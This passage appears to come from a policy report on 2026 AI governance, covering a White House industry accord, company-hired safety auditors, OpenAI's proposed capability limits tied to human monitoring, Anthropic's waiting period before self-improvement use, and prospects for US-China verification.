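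The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

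The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those auditors could check training-compute totals if the January standards required it. That would help American analysts, but China would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company.

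On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, whose merits are disputed, and said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

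Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Making developers prove that they have adequate safeguards would be a real change, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But the requirement has no effect until someone sets the level at which it applies, and the proposal leaves that to society.

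On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A waiting period is easier to agree on than a cap because nobody has to estimate C* to set one, but it would not stop a run large enough to be dangerous.

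Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for a treaty like theirs did not yet exist. The American and Chinese governments could still begin with the joint training experiments, which don't require a treaty or access to company secrets.
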